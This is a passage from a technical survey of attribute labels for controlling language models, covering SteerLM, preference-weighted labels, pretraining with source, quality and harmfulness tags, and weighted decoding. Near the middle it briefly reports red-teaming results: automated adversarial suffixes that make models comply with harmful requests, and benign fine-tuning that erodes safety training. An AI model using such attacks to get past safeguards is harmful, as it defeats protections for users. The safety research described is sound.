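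To use the model, someone sets the levels in a line between the prompt and the response. Shortened to three attributes, it looks like this:

quality:9,toxicity:0,humor:6

*HelpSteer* (2023) repeated the recipe with Llama 2 models, nine attributes and levels from 0 to 4.

### What a requested level means

The model never learns what humour is, only which responses came with which labels. By Bayes' rule,

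P(y | x, v) ∝ P(y | x) · P(v | x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the response and v the levels. The first factor is how common the response is in the training data, and the second is how likely the scorer is to give it these levels. Since the scorer always assigned the levels it considered most likely, the second factor is either one or zero. A perfectly trained model would therefore write like the training data, restricted to responses that the scorer rated exactly this way.

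When asked for a joke, SteerLM told one with humour set to 9, but at 6 or below it answered "I don't know any jokes" instead of telling a milder one. Most replies to such requests that got low humour scores in its training data probably contained no joke, so the model learned to reply without one.

The scorer's biases become part of the label too. Dong and colleagues got better results with the scorer's labels than with the volunteers' own ratings, probably because the scorer applied a single standard to every answer. But a consistent standard removes only random disagreement. If nearly all volunteers gave long answers higher marks, the scorer learns to do the same, and asking for quality 9 then partly means asking for a longer answer.

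Changing one attribute shifts a second one further when the two are more closely correlated. If helpfulness and length are linearly related with a correlation of 0.5, responses two standard deviations above average in helpfulness will be, on average, one standard deviation longer than usual. With quality and helpfulness set to 9, SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT-3.5. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Dong and colleagues did not report the length at other settings. A separate label for length would let users ask for short, helpful answers, if the training data contains enough of them.

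### How closely do the scores follow the request?

Dong and colleagues tested the toxicity label on 100 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. A separate classifier rated the responses from 0 to 1:

| Requested toxicity | Measured toxicity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The order is right, but the whole range covers only 0.04 points, and more than half of the increase comes between levels 0 and 3. The other labels may be one reason. If they stayed at their usual settings, the line also included quality 9 and inappropriateness 0, which toxic responses rarely get. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) calls SteerLM's calibration excellent, but these figures show only that the model gets the order right. The same paper notes that researchers have done little systematic work on how attributes interfere with each other.

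*HelpSteer2* (2024) identifies a weakness in SteerLM's training, which doesn't explicitly enforce that responses match the requested levels. In the revised version, SteerLM 2.0, the model also generates several responses to a request. Training then moves the model's probabilities for these responses closer to those implied by the scorer's ratings.

### Trade-offs between scores

Requesting a score is an idea from reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. Chen, Lu and colleagues trained *Decision Transformer* (2021) on recorded sequences of actions, such as those from games. They labeled each point with the *return*, the total reward still to come. To make the model act well, they gave it a high return and had it predict the matching actions. In a game the label changes as rewards arrive, but a chat response usually gets a single score at the end, so the label stays fixed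 and becomes an ordinary control signal. A bad move can lead to a high return by luck, just as a bad answer can get a high score by mistake, and the model learns from both as if they were good.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, extended this method to several scores. They scored each response for properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness, using reward models trained to rate responses as people would. They rescaled the scores for each property to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and added them to the prompt to one decimal place. In a test with a single score, responses scored higher when the prompt requested a higher score.

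Existing data contains few responses that score high on everything, so Yang and colleagues had the model write 20,000 more, requesting the maximum for every score but one. They discarded those that fell below a threshold on all scores and trained on the rest.

Users often know how much each attribute matters to them but not which scores to request. With two attributes, Yang and colleagues request the maximum score for any attribute with a weight of at least 0.5, and proportionally lower scores for smaller weights. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3, they request maximum helpfulness and a harmlessness score 60% of the way from the lowest to the highest in the data. Using the weights directly, which would mean requesting 70% and 30% here, gave worse results, probably because the requested scores are lower than the model can deliver on both attributes.

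Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, instead changed the training so that it penalises missing the requested level. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on responses labelled with tokens such as "Helpfulness: 5". Then they used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one while lowering that of the worse one. Which response counts as better depends on the request. Each attribute i contributes

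−λ_i |p_i − c_i| if the user requested level c_i, and p_i otherwise

to a weighted sum, where p_i is the response's actual score and λ_i sets how strictly the request applies. If the user asks for helpfulness 3, a response that scores 3 beats one that scores 5, as long as their other scores are equal.

### Labels or ordinary preference training?

Guo and colleagues compared their model with versions of the same Mistral model that they had trained without labels on the same data. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 10:

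| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no labels | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| DPO in stages, no labels | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| Label for helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Label for honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Label for harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

Each label gave the best result for its own attribute, but often much worse results for the others. Guo and colleagues report an average of 7.69 for their method, but they got it by using the helpfulness label in the helpfulness test, the honesty label in the honesty test and so on. With any single label used in every test, the model did no better on average than staged training without labels. The labels therefore help only if the user or the system can choose the right one for each question.

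Requesting helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness all at once might avoid that choice. In one example, the model answered a question about hiding money from the police. With helpfulness and honesty at 5, it listed offshore accounts and shell companies. When harmlessness was also at 5, it warned that this was illegal and suggested legal ways to protect wealth. The main comparison doesn't include this setting, so it's unclear how well it works in general.

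Labels more clearly reduce the computation needed for training. Yang and colleagues used 1,477 hours of processor time to train five models by reinforcement learning, one for each balance between two scores. Training a single model with labels took 153 hours, and that model could follow any balance. It also reached better combinations of scores, according to the reward models that supplied its labels. The comparison is fair because the competing models were trained on the same reward models, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the responses.

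The evidence for SteerLM is harder to interpret. GPT-4 scored SteerLM's answers to 80 questions at 104% of ChatGPT-3.5's total, and those of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained by reinforcement learning at 94%. These models differ in size and training data, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Dong and colleagues' own model scored 80% when trained on the same conversations without labels, and 96% when trained with the volunteers' ratings as labels. This shows that labels improve on plain imitation, but not that they beat preference training. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) compared its own version of SteerLM with DPO more directly. The SteerLM version moved far from the starting model and reached a very high perplexity, while the DPO model did not.

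All these methods also require developers to choose the attributes before training, so users can't request an attribute that nobody labelled. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-picked list with 844 features derived from another model's internal states. A user describes the behaviour they want in a sentence, and a small trained mapping converts that sentence into a combination of these features.

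## What do source, quality and safety labels added in pretraining achieve?

Safety labels added in pretraining can make a model's output far less toxic. Source labels speed up its learning a little, and users can steer the output by changing them. But a model trained with labels may do worse without one. How much worse depends partly on whether it is also trained to infer the label from the text.

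*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict enormous amounts of ordinary text, mostly from the web. Developers then *fine-tune* it on a smaller set of chosen examples. Keskar and colleagues used source labels during pretraining when they built CTRL in 2019. They wanted to control the model's output, and didn't test whether the labels made it safer or better at other tasks.

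### Good and bad sentences

Web text contains insults, private phone numbers and badly written code, and a model trained to predict it learns to write these. Developers can remove such text, but then the model misses whatever else it would have learned from it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) kept the text and labelled it.

The experiments used models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information, and following the official style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code. Those that reached a threshold got a "good" token in front, and the rest got a "bad" token. Text generation then started from the "good" token.

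The model learned to predict the label tokens as well as the text:

loss = −log P(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, …, c_n, x_n)

where x_i is the i-th sentence and c_i its label. It therefore practised both writing a sentence that fits its label and guessing from the preceding text whether the next sentence will be good or bad.

Over 4,096 generated samples, the model trained with labels had an average toxicity score of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without them. The same classifier labelled the training data and scored the output, so the model may have learned to produce some toxic text that the classifier misses, but this is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold drop.

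Korbak and colleagues compared labels with four other uses of the same scores. One discards documents with a low average score. Another trains the model to give the tokens in bad sentences a lower probability. The other two, taken from reinforcement learning, give better sentences more weight in the loss. They measured general ability by how closely a model's predictions matched those of GPT-3 or, for code, a related model. Only labels were among the best compromises between clean output and general ability on all three tasks. Discarding documents produced the best code style, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did.

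In theory, labelling bad text should lead to similar output to discarding it. A perfectly trained model that receives the label "good" writes like the good part of its training data, by the same argument as for SteerLM's levels, and a model given filtered data was trained on little else. But the labelled model also trains on the bad sentences, so it can learn facts and grammar from them while learning to associate their toxicity with a token that nobody will request.

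Labels worked better the earlier they were introduced. Korbak and colleagues added labels for some models only after half or 90% of the training data. In the personal-information task, the number of detected items per character rose from 0.0013 with labels throughout to 0.0018 with labels in only the second half and 0.0023 with labels in only the last tenth. However, the models that got labels later also saw fewer of them. Training a model with labels in only the first half would have helped to separate timing from amount.

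The labelled models also had weaknesses, including less varied output than ordinary models. On HumanEval, a test in which a model writes short programs, the labelled model did worse than the ordinary one, and three of the other four methods did at least as well as labels. Korbak and colleagues also used another language model to search for prompts that provoke bad output. After ten rounds, the labelled model's scores for toxicity and personal information were still up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's, but they had risen throughout the search and showed no sign of levelling off.

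These models were tiny by current standards. Later researchers, including Castillo and colleagues, have used larger ones and more kinds of labels.

### Web addresses as labels

Source labels take little work to add, because web text collections usually record each page's address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) introduced MeCo, a method that puts the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%. Unlike Korbak and colleagues, they computed the loss only on the document, because training the model to predict the address slightly worsened its results.

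Gao and colleagues' main model, which had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and common sense. A model trained without web addresses reached 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third. The gain appeared in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and with three collections of web text, but they ran each experiment only once.

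The model needed the unlabelled text to do well without addresses. A model trained with an address before every document averaged only 50.3% when tested without one. Spreading the unlabelled 10% evenly through training gave 56.4%, almost as good as saving it for the end.

When Gao and colleagues replaced each site name with its own random string, the average was again 56.7%, so the model didn't need to understand the addresses to learn faster. Apparently the label only has to show which documents belong together. Very large groups helped less. Labeling documents with only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave an average of 56.2%.

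### Why did the next study disagree?

A few months later, in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) tested full web addresses, quality scores with three levels, and topic and format labels with 576 possible combinations. Only the addresses sped up training. Adding a quality score to the address lowered the average score to 46.1%, below the 46.7% of a model without labels. MeCo also scored 46.7% in their setup, so its gain did not reproduce.

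| | Gao and colleagues | Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.6 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Training text | 160 billion tokens of filtered web text | 100 billion tokens of educational web text |
| Main label | Name of the site | Full address |
| Unlabelled 10% | At the end | Spread throughout |
| Average without labels | 55.7% | 46.7% |
| Average with addresses | 56.7% | 47.8% |
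| Data saved | 33% | 40% |

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. In both, adding addresses raised the average score by about one point, but the benefit of saving the unlabelled text for the end of training did not reproduce.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi suggest that different data, models and tests may be responsible. The data can't be the whole explanation, since addresses helped on their educational text when the unlabelled documents were spread throughout. The tests could matter more. Both groups used many of the same question sets, but Gao and colleagues asked each question in two formats and counted the better result, which could shift an average by more than the gain in dispute. Chance may also contribute, because the two schedules differed by only 0.3 points in the original study. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each matters.

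The disagreement about topics is easier to explain, because the second study used much broader topic labels. Gao and colleagues had a language model describe each document in two or three words, such as "technology leader biography", and these descriptions worked almost as well as addresses (56.6%).

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, therefore tested broad and detailed versions of the same labels, again with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The detailed quality score had two digits, such as 37 instead of 4, and a language model wrote the detailed topics freely. They also tried putting the labels after the text. The table shows average accuracy in percent, compared with 46.7 without labels:

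| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |

This revises the earlier finding that only web addresses speed up training. Of the four labels placed before the text, only the two detailed ones helped. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues conclude that a label's detail determines whether it helps, but this can't be the only factor. The 576 combinations can convey more information than a score between 25 and 50, but only the score helped. Five extra tokens that were the same for every document, much like a learned prefix, also raised the average to 47.1%. The ranking of the labels is uncertain because the differences are so small.

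A model trained with both the address and the detailed score as labels learned faster at first, but by the end it was about as good as one trained without labels.

The amount of attention a label receives is also a poor guide to its usefulness. The model attended heavily to the opening characters that nearly all web addresses share, but using only these characters as the label gave 46.6%, no better than using no label.

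### Short prompts

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that training with web addresses clearly helped only when the prompt included five worked examples before the question. Without examples, the model trained with addresses scored 46.9%, the ordinary model 46.7%, and the model trained with quality labels 45.8%.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, had just found a much stronger version of this pattern in artificial languages. Their "sentences" were strings of symbols that a grammar produced in five steps. Each step had two alternative sets of rules, which made 2⁵ = 32 grammars, and five labels were enough to identify the grammar. Half of the training strings came with labels and the other half with blanks. The researchers then gave the model the beginning of a string without labels and measured how often it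 completed the string grammatically (in percent):

| Labels in training | First 5 symbols given | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 83 | 82 | 83 |
| One | 80 | 82 | 88 | 86 |
| Three | 7 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| All five | 0 | 74 | 83 | 82 |

Training with three labels helped slightly if the prompt was long enough, but it made the model almost useless with five symbols. Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts:

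P(y | x) = Σ_j P(j | x) · P(y | x, j)

Here x is the prompt, y the continuation and j the labels. Without labels, a model has to infer the likely labels from the prompt (the first factor) and then write a continuation that fits them (the second). Adding labels in training makes the second factor easier to learn, but the model is trained less on the first, because half of the training strings already contain the labels. When the prompt is long, the labels are easy to infer, so the reduced training on the first factor does no harm and the model still does better on the second.

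Tests of the hidden states support this. After five symbols, simple classifiers could identify the grammar from the hidden states of a model trained without labels, but did no better than chance for models trained with three or five labels.

At the fifth position, the prediction loss was almost the same without labels (0.8867) as with all five (0.8866). This result doesn't fit so well, because a model that can't identify the grammar should also be worse at predicting the next symbol. Perhaps the errors only become serious when the model has to write many symbols in a row, since a single wrong one makes the whole string ungrammatical.

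The collapse is probably less severe with real text, because a web address doesn't determine most of a page's content, whereas the artificial labels specified the grammar exactly. The small differences in the tests without worked examples also suggest this.

The formula also suggests why a label placed after the text can help, even though it can't steer the text before it. If the loss includes the label, the model has to learn P(j | x), the factor that suffers when labels come first. This may explain some of the gains in the right-hand column of the earlier table. However, although the model with two-digit scores after the text learned to predict them very accurately, its hidden states contained less information about the topic than those of the model with three levels. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues suspect that it had specialised too much in predicting scores.

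### Steering with source labels

A user can also influence the output by putting a web address before the prompt. Gao and colleagues gave their MeCo model questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, without worked examples. It answered 54.7% correctly with no address, 60.9% with a trivia website's address, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. With Wikipedia's address, the toxicity of its output was several times lower than that of an ordinary model given no address. The labels still had an effect though the final 10% of training was unlabelled.

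Gao and colleagues also tried invented addresses, choosing a suitable one for each test, such as "factquizmaster" for a science quiz. These raised the MeCo model's average score from 56.7% to 57.2% when prompts included worked examples, while the ordinary model gained 0.1 points. Although "factquizmaster" was not in the training data, "fact" and "quiz" appeared there in other names, unlike the parts of a random string. The wording of a label therefore matters for this kind of steering, even though it made no difference to the speed of learning.

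The broad topic and format labels that didn't speed up training could still steer the output. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi had GPT-4o rate continuations of 50 health prompts from 1 to 10 for qualities such as correctness and relevance. The average was 8.0 without a label and 8.3 with the label for a health article. Guidance, which strengthens the label's effect during generation, raised it to 9.1. For history prompts, the label alone made almost no difference (5.2 with it, 5.4 without), but guidance raised the rating to 7.2.

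These ratings measure the quality of the text more than how well it matches the label, and text that matches its label can still be false. When given the web address of a medical news site, the model continued "Paris is known for" with medical discoveries, including insulin and X-rays. Insulin was discovered in Toronto and X-rays in Würzburg.

Source labels have a more practical use when the right answer depends on the source. *MAPLE* (2026) tested this with news from different places and found that adding labels in pretraining gave a modest but consistent improvement over supplying them only with the question. Most of the useful information probably came from the web address, since it often reveals the country and the news outlet.

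*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) also uses such labels in a large model, one that uses 11 billion parameters for each token. Every pretraining text begins with labels for its content type, language, domain and source. At first the model also learned to predict these labels. Later training excluded them from the loss, on the assumption that the model already knew how to use them. The paper justifies the method mainly by citing earlier research, so it shows that labels are practical at this scale but gives little evidence of how much they help.

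### A tag for harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text for harmfulness and inserted a special token, the harmfulness tag, at random positions in unsafe passages only. The number of tags was 5% of the passage's length. The model therefore learned to predict the tag whenever the preceding text looked harmful.

This turns the tag into a built-in detector of harmful text. At each position, the model should give the tag a probability of about 5% if it assigns near-certainty to the passage being harmful, about 2.5% if it rates harmful and safe as equally likely, and close to zero if the text is clearly safe. The probability of Korbak and colleagues' "bad" token also indicates how likely the text is to be harmful, but only at the start of a sentence.

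*Safe Beam Search* uses this estimate during generation. Ordinary beam search extends several unfinished versions of the text at once and keeps the most probable ones. The safe version adds a check at every step:

1. Extend each version by several possible next tokens.
2. For each result, compute the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
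4. Keep the most probable of the rest.

The check is relative, so it discards half of the versions even if all of them are harmless. If all of them are harmful, it keeps the less suspicious half.

Maini and colleagues combined the tag with other measures in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They had language models rewrite harmful text with explanations of the risks, and added examples of refusals and texts about why certain behaviour is wrong. After ordinary safety training, all their models looked almost perfectly safe, including one pretrained on raw web text. The difference appeared when they fine-tuned the models on harmless maths problems, which can weaken safety training. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests:

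| Pretraining data | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% |
| Moral education added as well | 20.0% |
| Harmfulness tag as well | about 8% |

Training only on the safest text made the model less safe than training on all the text, perhaps because it never learned to recognise harmful requests. The tag brought the largest single improvement, although the last result apparently also depends on Safe Beam Search.

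When the tag appeared only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that the tag has to be part of pretraining. But they describe that model's pretraining as standard, so it probably also lacked the rewritten texts, refusals and moral education. Adding the tag in fine-tuning cut the rate by roughly a quarter (from 38.8% to 30%) and adding it in pretraining cut it by more than half (from 20% to 8%), each compared with the corresponding model without a tag. These reductions still favour tagging in pretraining, but by less than comparing 8% with 30% would.

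Developers can also train for safety during pretraining without labels. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model rewrote unsafe continuations and judged the new model's own attempts.

### When should safety measures start?

The results so far suggest that labels should start as early as possible. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, with the same measures and model size and 600 billion tokens. One model received the tagged, rewritten and refusal texts from the start, another after 20% of training and a third after 60%. The second and third models trained only on safe text until then, and a fourth did so throughout.

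The best point in pretraining to introduce the tags depended on how the model generated text. With Safe Beam Search, models were safest when the tags were used from the start, both before and after fine-tuning on maths. This makes sense because the method relies on accurately estimating whether a text is harmful, and longer training with the tags gives the model more practice. Simple classifiers could also separate harmful from safe text more easily using these models' final hidden states.

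With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% usually gave the safest models. After the maths fine-tuning, the best starting point was around 20%. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may first need a general grasp of language, and that safety examples shown before then could teach it only shallow rules. They didn't test this explanation.

Models that started later also did worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. The model that started immediately answered 12.7% of questions correctly, compared with 10.0% for a start after 20% of pretraining, 5.8% for a start after 60%, and 6.0% with safe text only. The average over seven tests varied much less, from 35.6% to 37.2%. The rewritten texts may have contributed to the gain in knowledge, so it doesn't necessarily come from the tags.

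As in the experiment by Korbak and colleagues, starting earlier also means training on more safety data. Sam and colleagues point out that the models with the most safety data weren't always the safest, so the amount alone can't explain the results. But the variation they report for ordinary sampling seems to come from generating several sets of answers with the same models, so repeating the pretraining could change which starting time is best.

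Attackers can reverse the ranking of starting times for Safe Beam Search. Sam and colleagues used an automated search for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. With Safe Beam Search, models were considerably more robust to these attacks if the safety measures started after 20% or 60% of training than if they started at the beginning. With ordinary sampling, the starting time made no noticeable difference.

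## Which attributes and settings does a model fail to learn?

Models readily learn attributes that show in a few words, such as whether a reply is a question. They often fail to learn how closely a reply should relate to the message before it, and they follow a label less reliably when similar training inputs usually had a different label. The way a setting is encoded strongly affects how well a model follows values outside its training data. When asked for sentences longer than any it had trained on, one model got the length exactly right 93% of the time if the length was given as a plain number, but only 10% of the time if each length had its own learned vector.

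### How much can a label lower the loss?

Suppose a model predicts as well as possible. Its average loss on an output Y given an input X is then the *entropy* H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the output that remains, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip, or 0.69 in the natural logarithms of the loss formula. Adding a label C lowers the loss by

I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

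This difference, called *conditional mutual information*, is the only reason the model learns to use the label. If developers compute the label from the output, the difference equals H(C | X), the uncertainty about the label given only the input.

A yes/no label with equally common values can therefore reduce the loss on a reply by at most 1 bit. The chat model of See and colleagues had a perplexity of 26.8, or 4.7 bits per token, before they added any labels. At that rate, the loss on a 13-token reply is about 60 bits, so even perfect use of the label would reduce it by less than 2%. The label helps less when the input already predicts it. If the input makes one value 90% certain, the label adds only 0.47 bits of information, and at 99% only 0.08 bits.

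A small reduction in loss can still be easy to learn if it is concentrated on a single token. One bit spread over a whole reply is hard to detect among the other 59 bits, but one bit on a single token, as in the choice between "Gib" and "Geben", can remove most of that token's loss.

### Four attributes of a chatbot

See and colleagues tried to control four attributes on PersonaChat, a dataset of about 9,000 training conversations. In each, two people got to know each other while playing characters described in sentences such as "I'm left handed". They first trained a two-layer LSTM encoder-decoder with attention on 2.5 million Twitter messages with their replies, then on PersonaChat. For conditional training, they joined a vector of ten numbers to the decoder's input at every step and continued training. Each setting applied to a whole conversation.

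**Questions.** The label ran from 0 to 10, and 70% of the training replies labeled 7, for example, contained a question mark. The share of generated replies with a question mark rose from 1.40% at setting 0 to 97.72% at setting 10. The model learned this even though the label gave at most 0.36 bits of information per reply, since a label of 7 doesn't determine whether a particular reply is a question. A constant push suits this task because it only has to raise the scores of a few words and the question mark.

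The top setting worked less well when combined with another control. See and colleagues also penalised pairs of words that the model had used in its earlier replies, and the share of questions at setting 10 fell to 79.67%. The penalty made it hard for the model to write "do you" or "what is" a second time. When they applied the penalty only to choose among finished candidate replies, the share rose to 99.54%, but the rate of repeated word pairs increased from 1.3% to 7.6%.

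**Rare words.** The model varied word rarity over a much narrower range. On a scale from 0 to 1, average rarity rose from 0.15 at the lowest setting to 0.25 at the highest. Human replies averaged 0.21.

See and colleagues labeled each reply by its relatedness, meaning its similarity to the partner's last message, but the model barely learned the connection. The constant push explains this better than a lack of information does. It can make a question mark more likely in any conversation, but it can't by itself favor "latte" after a message about coffee and "funeral" after one about a death. For that, the later layers would have to learn to combine the label with the message. The label probably carried enough information. If See and colleagues used ten groups of equal size, as they did for word rarity, it carried up to 3.3 bits, about nine times as much as the question label.

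Conditional training failed to control repetition because the training data contained too few repetitive replies for the model to learn what the label meant. The repetition arose mostly from the model's own generation. In human replies, under 5% of word pairs had appeared in the same speaker's earlier replies, compared with 47% for the uncontrolled model.

### Forcing an attribute with weighted decoding

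See and colleagues controlled repetition and relatedness with *weighted decoding* instead. This method leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its scores as it writes. Each possible next word w gets the score

log P(w | x, y_<t) + Σ λ_i f_i(w)

where f_i(w) is a feature of the word and λ_i is a weight that the user chooses. For relatedness, the feature is the similarity between the word's embedding and a vector for the partner's message. At a weight of 5, a word whose similarity is higher by 0.5 has its odds multiplied by e^2.5, or about 12.

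This requires no training examples of the attribute, and a high enough weight can force almost any word into the text. Average relatedness rose from 0.14 without the feature to 0.73 at a weight of 13. When the partner asked about getting coffee, the model with a weight of 5 answered, "I do, usually at starbucks." At a weight of 11, it listed drinks: "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc."

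The feature is weak because it describes single words, while the attribute often belongs to the whole sentence. See and colleagues tried to control question-asking with a list of question words. A negative weight on those words also discouraged statements such as "I'm learning how to knit", and a positive weight could produce "Who? When? How?".

An exact method would multiply each word's probability by the chance that the finished text has the attribute. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) explains that this is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about 10^94 continuations. *Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (2026) describes a model that plans the meaning of a text before choosing the words. In tests, it controlled sentiment better and produced more varied wording than DExperts, a weighted-decoding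 method.

### What did people think of the chatbots?

More than 100 people rated each of 28 versions of the chatbot after a six-turn conversation. These are some of the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Partner | Engaging | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.31 | 3.84 |
| Uncontrolled model | 2.35 | 3.40 |
| Repetition penalty only | 2.89 | 3.68 |
| Penalty and question label 7 | 3.07 | 3.53 |
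| Penalty and rarity label 7 | 3.00 | 3.59 |
| Penalty and rarity weight 4 | 2.99 | 3.63 |
| Penalty and rarity weight 8 | 2.40 | 2.91 |
| Penalty and relatedness weight 13 | 2.10 | 2.70 |

Most of the improvement came from the repetition penalty. The question label added another 0.18 points, but so few people rated each version that this could be chance. With that setting, the chatbot asked questions in 66% of its replies, more than twice the human rate of 29%. Controlling relatedness didn't make the chatbot more engaging at any weight, though See and colleagues had read 100 examples and expected a weight of 5 to help.

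High weights did clear damage, while every label setting that people rated scored at least 3.5 for making sense. See and colleagues conclude that learned control is safer. But a moderate weight did as well as the label in this table and better in a direct test, where people read pairs of conversations and chose the more interesting chatbot. One chatbot in each pair had only the repetition penalty. People chose the version with a rarity weight of 4 over it 75.5% of the time, and the version with rarity label 7 only 56.2% of the time.

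### What else does a label change?

The two versions in that test used words of nearly the same average rarity, but the weighted one asked a question in 45.5% of its replies and the labelled one in only 16.5%. This may be one reason people found the labelled version less interesting. The effect gets stronger at higher settings:

| Rarity label | Average word rarity | Replies with a question |
|---|---|---|
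| 0 | 0.148 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 0.192 | 29.5% |
| 7 | 0.216 | 16.5% |
| 9 | 0.246 | 8.5% |

Questions between strangers mostly consist of common words, so few of the training replies with a high rarity label would have been questions. The model therefore learned to write few questions when given that label. This is called *confounding*, where the model associates a label with both its attribute and whatever usually accompanied that attribute in the data.

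Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, express the problem in a formula. If z is the accompanying property, ordinary conditional training learns

P(y | c) = Σ_z P(y | c, z) · P(z | c)

The last factor is the link between the attribute and its companion. To control the attribute alone, a model should use

P(y | do(c)) = Σ_z P(y | c, z) · P(z)

where do(c) means setting the attribute without changing how common each z is.

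They tested this on 510,000 reviews, chosen so that 90% of the restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of the others were negative. When they asked an ordinary conditional model for a particular sentiment, 79.1% of its reviews had it. In 78.7% of the reviews, the sentiment matched the category (positive for restaurants, negative for everything else), where 50% would mean no link. The classifier used to measure this mislabeled about 15% of real reviews. At the same error rate on generated reviews, a model that fully reproduced the 90% link would score about 78%, so this model probably did reproduce it fully.

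Their own model represents everything except sentiment as a hidden vector z, and samples z independently of the requested sentiment when generating text. During training, it also generates versions of each review with the opposite sentiment. One loss term trains it to write text that a classifier labels with the new sentiment, and others train it to keep z the same. Fewer than 2% of the training reviews had a category label. Sentiment accuracy rose to 96.3%, but the match with the category fell to 59.8%.

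Without the terms that keep z the same, accuracy was still 91.1%, but the category match rose to 89.2%, higher than with no correction. The classifier had trained on the same skewed reviews, so it probably associated restaurants with positive sentiment. Training a model using a classifier's feedback can therefore improve attribute accuracy while strengthening confounding.

A classifier that labels text for toxicity can learn to treat a harmless word as toxic if the word often appears in toxic sentences. *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation* (2023) proposes scoring each word by how much the sentence's toxicity changes when something else replaces it.

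The correction may reduce fluency. Hu and Li also generated short biographies from data in which gender matched a group of occupations 95% of the time. Their method reduced the measured match from 84.7% to 62.4%, but perplexity under a separate language model rose from 17 to 32. People noticed less of a difference, rating the fluency of the method's biographies 4.25 out of 5 and that of a conventional model's 4.43.

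### When the input points to another label

Confounding can also make a model fail to follow the label. Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022), in *FAST*, trained BART to write headlines for 88,596 news articles, with a token for "short" or "long" and the cutoff between them at 55 characters. The generated headlines had the requested length 89.6% of the time when the token matched the length of the article's real headline, but only 64.1% of the time when they reversed the token.

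A classifier could guess the headline's length from the article alone with 73% accuracy, compared with 64% for always guessing the more common length. Longer articles tended to have longer headlines, and certain words also helped, such as "Saildrone" for short headlines and "usa today" for long ones. By the binary entropy formula, 73% accuracy means that the length label added at most 0.84 bits of information beyond the article.

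Few training articles that look like ones with long headlines have the token "short". Mistakes on this combination therefore add little to the total loss, and the model can do fairly well by relying partly on the article. A perfect model would still always produce a short headline when given the token "short", because every training headline with that token really was short.

One correction is to train the model more often on the unusual combinations. Chai and colleagues estimated the probability of each example's label given its article, then sampled the example in proportion to the inverse of that probability. If a certain kind of article has a short headline 20% of the time, each short example gets a weight of 5 and each long one a weight of 1.25, so both lengths appear equally often.

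Their second correction, FAST, creates the missing examples:

1. Train a model with labels in the usual way.
2. Have it write a new output for each input with every label that the original output didn't have.
3. Discard outputs that don't match their label.
4. Train again on the original and new examples together.

This table shows the percentage of each model's outputs that matched the requested label. The headline test used equal numbers of short and long requests. The second task was to write the next sentence of a summary of peer reviews with a given intent, and the third was to write search ads with a given kind of appeal.

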